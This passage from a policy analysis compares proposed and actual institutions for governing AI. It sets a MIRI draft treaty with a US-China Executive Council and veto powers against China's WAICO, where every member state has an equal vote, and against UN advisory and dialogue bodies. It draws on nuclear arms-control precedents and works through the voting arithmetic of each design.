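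The second estimate also shows why the two would need other governments to find chips, admit inspectors and stop their own researchers from working on more capable AI. Scher and colleagues think most countries would join because of American and Chinese influence, the offer of security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant countries could face sanctions. Those outside the agreement would face export controls and, if they tried to build superintelligence, possibly stronger measures to disrupt the work.

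These countries would accept heavy duties without a vote on how to apply them. Those with large AI industries could demand seats on the Executive Council in return, as West Germany and Italy successfully did at the IAEA.

The veto would also let the United States and China block each other, but no other country could stop them if both wanted to raise the limits or start a joint project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest strict conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record over several years of solving AI safety problems, but leave the exact terms open. They say a mistake could kill everyone on Earth, so it is hard to justify letting two governments take that risk for all the others.

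A partial remedy would be to require much wider agreement to loosen the limits than to tighten them. The Council could still react quickly to a new danger, while decisions to accept more danger, which are less urgent, could wait for other countries to agree. This might deter the United States and China, though, because each would be giving other states a say over when its own companies could resume work.

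Deadlock is less worrying here than in the Security Council. When permanent members veto a resolution on a war, the fighting continues. If the United States and China fell out over Taiwan and stopped agreeing on anything, the ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would remain in force on paper, and each country could still check on the other with its own intelligence agencies. But they could not lower the limits as algorithms improved, so a long quarrel would gradually weaken the agreement.

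Nuclear history offers some support for a two-state body, but one with a narrower job. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the committee that negotiated the NPT, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts. Other governments won important changes, including a promise by all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The IAEA, where neither superpower had a veto, carried out the inspections. When the two countries agreed to limit their own missiles in 1972, they set up a commission with no other members to handle compliance questions.

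The superpowers used a two-state commission to supervise limits on themselves and a much broader board to supervise everyone else. The MIRI draft gives both jobs to one Executive Council. Splitting the jobs between two bodies would answer part of the complaint that other countries have no voice, and would still let the United States and China deal directly with each other on the limits that concern them most.

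### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They proposed starting with measures to build confidence and make each side's activities more visible.

The two governments have since taken small steps in that direction. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control.

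US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

These steps commit the two governments to much less than an Executive Council would. A channel for incidents obliges each government to answer the other's calls, whereas a joint council would let each veto decisions about the other's most valuable industry. The inspections would probably also reveal a good deal about that industry. The talks make one part of the MIRI design more plausible, because the two governments have chosen to discuss these dangers with each other rather than in a larger group.

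### A seat for every member in Shanghai

Guterres argued for the opposite approach in Shanghai in July 2026, the day after the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based there. He said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

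China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July, including China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that more soon followed, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam on 31 July. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai.

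WAICO has only two main organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the Council can act only if two thirds of all member states attend. It must first try to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The Council elects its own chairperson, taking geographical balance into account.

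These rules imply that every member sits on the Council and that WAICO would have no smaller governing body. The rules that Magliveras describes give China no reserved seat, extra votes or veto. The numbers below are based on the assumption that every member has a seat.

| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass a decision if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes to pass a decision if every member votes | Votes to block it if every member votes |
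|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives thirteen as the fewest votes that could carry a decision among 29 members, but two thirds of twenty, rounded up, is fourteen. The row for three members matters because the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. He warns that a single vote might then pass a decision. This could happen only if the other members present abstained, but he is right that two or three countries could end up running an organisation meant for the whole world.

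China was the first to ratify, on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. The Council still has to adopt its rules of procedure, its financial regulations and a scale of contributions, and it approves applications for membership. The next countries to ratify will have an advantage beyond the voting rules, because the earliest members can settle much of this before others join. Similarly, the IAEA's preparatory commission chose most of the agency's first Board.

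Money could also give some members influence. Magliveras explains that annual contributions to WAICO will follow the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes and may also depend on a country's level of development. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort its purposes. Paying more brings no extra votes, but a secretariat that relies on a few large donors will probably listen to them.

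### What equal votes cost China

China has one vote in 38, although it has far more AI compute than any other member and about two fifths of the members' combined population. An equal vote was probably easy for China to accept, because WAICO has little power that others could use against it. The functions Magliveras lists include training, research cooperation, coordinating technical standards, and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. None of them involves inspecting data centres or limiting the training of models, and the agreement covers only civilian AI.

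China will also supply much of what the other members want. Veronika Blablová writes in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that it has promised training for developing countries, cooperation centres and a weather warning system that uses AI. She thinks WAICO mostly gathers existing bilateral projects into an institution and could give China a reliable group of supporters at the UN. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 sees a more deliberate attempt to build a parallel system in which governments control information.

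Their readings are compatible, because a country that provides the models, the training and the headquarters can shape the standards without winning a vote on them. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standards policy in China, likewise leaves open whether members will have real influence or simply adopt Chinese-led standards. Still, thirteen members could block a proposal if every member voted, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

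SESEC lists 37 early members of WAICO, including Brazil, South Africa, Malaysia and Serbia. The list does not include the United States, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands. These countries could apply, since WAICO is open to all states, but without them its Council cannot for now agree on limits for most of the world's frontier AI, even if its members want to.

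The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which is open to some countries outside Europe, also gives every party a seat in its main organ, the Conference of the Parties. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe. In August 2026, Magliveras wrote that nobody had ratified it.

### Forty experts instead of states

In part of its work on AI, the UN has avoided the problem of state seats by using an advisory body whose members served in a personal capacity. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), that body's final report, did not recommend setting up an international AI agency immediately, but said governments might need a stronger institution, with powers to verify and enforce rules, if the risks became more serious. It also found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, and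 seven belonged to all of them.

In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of forty experts to assess the risks and benefits of AI. The Secretary-General proposes the experts after an open call for nominations, and the Assembly appoints them. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. A country's AI capability therefore does not guarantee it a place on the panel.

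Governments and others meet in the Global Dialogue, which held its first session in July 2026. When the Assembly created it, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called the full participation of developing countries essential, according to Xinhua. The Dialogue lets these countries participate more fully than a two-state council could, but it can't adopt binding rules. The United States has objected even to this limited arrangement, and the Assembly appointed the forty experts in February 2026 over US opposition.
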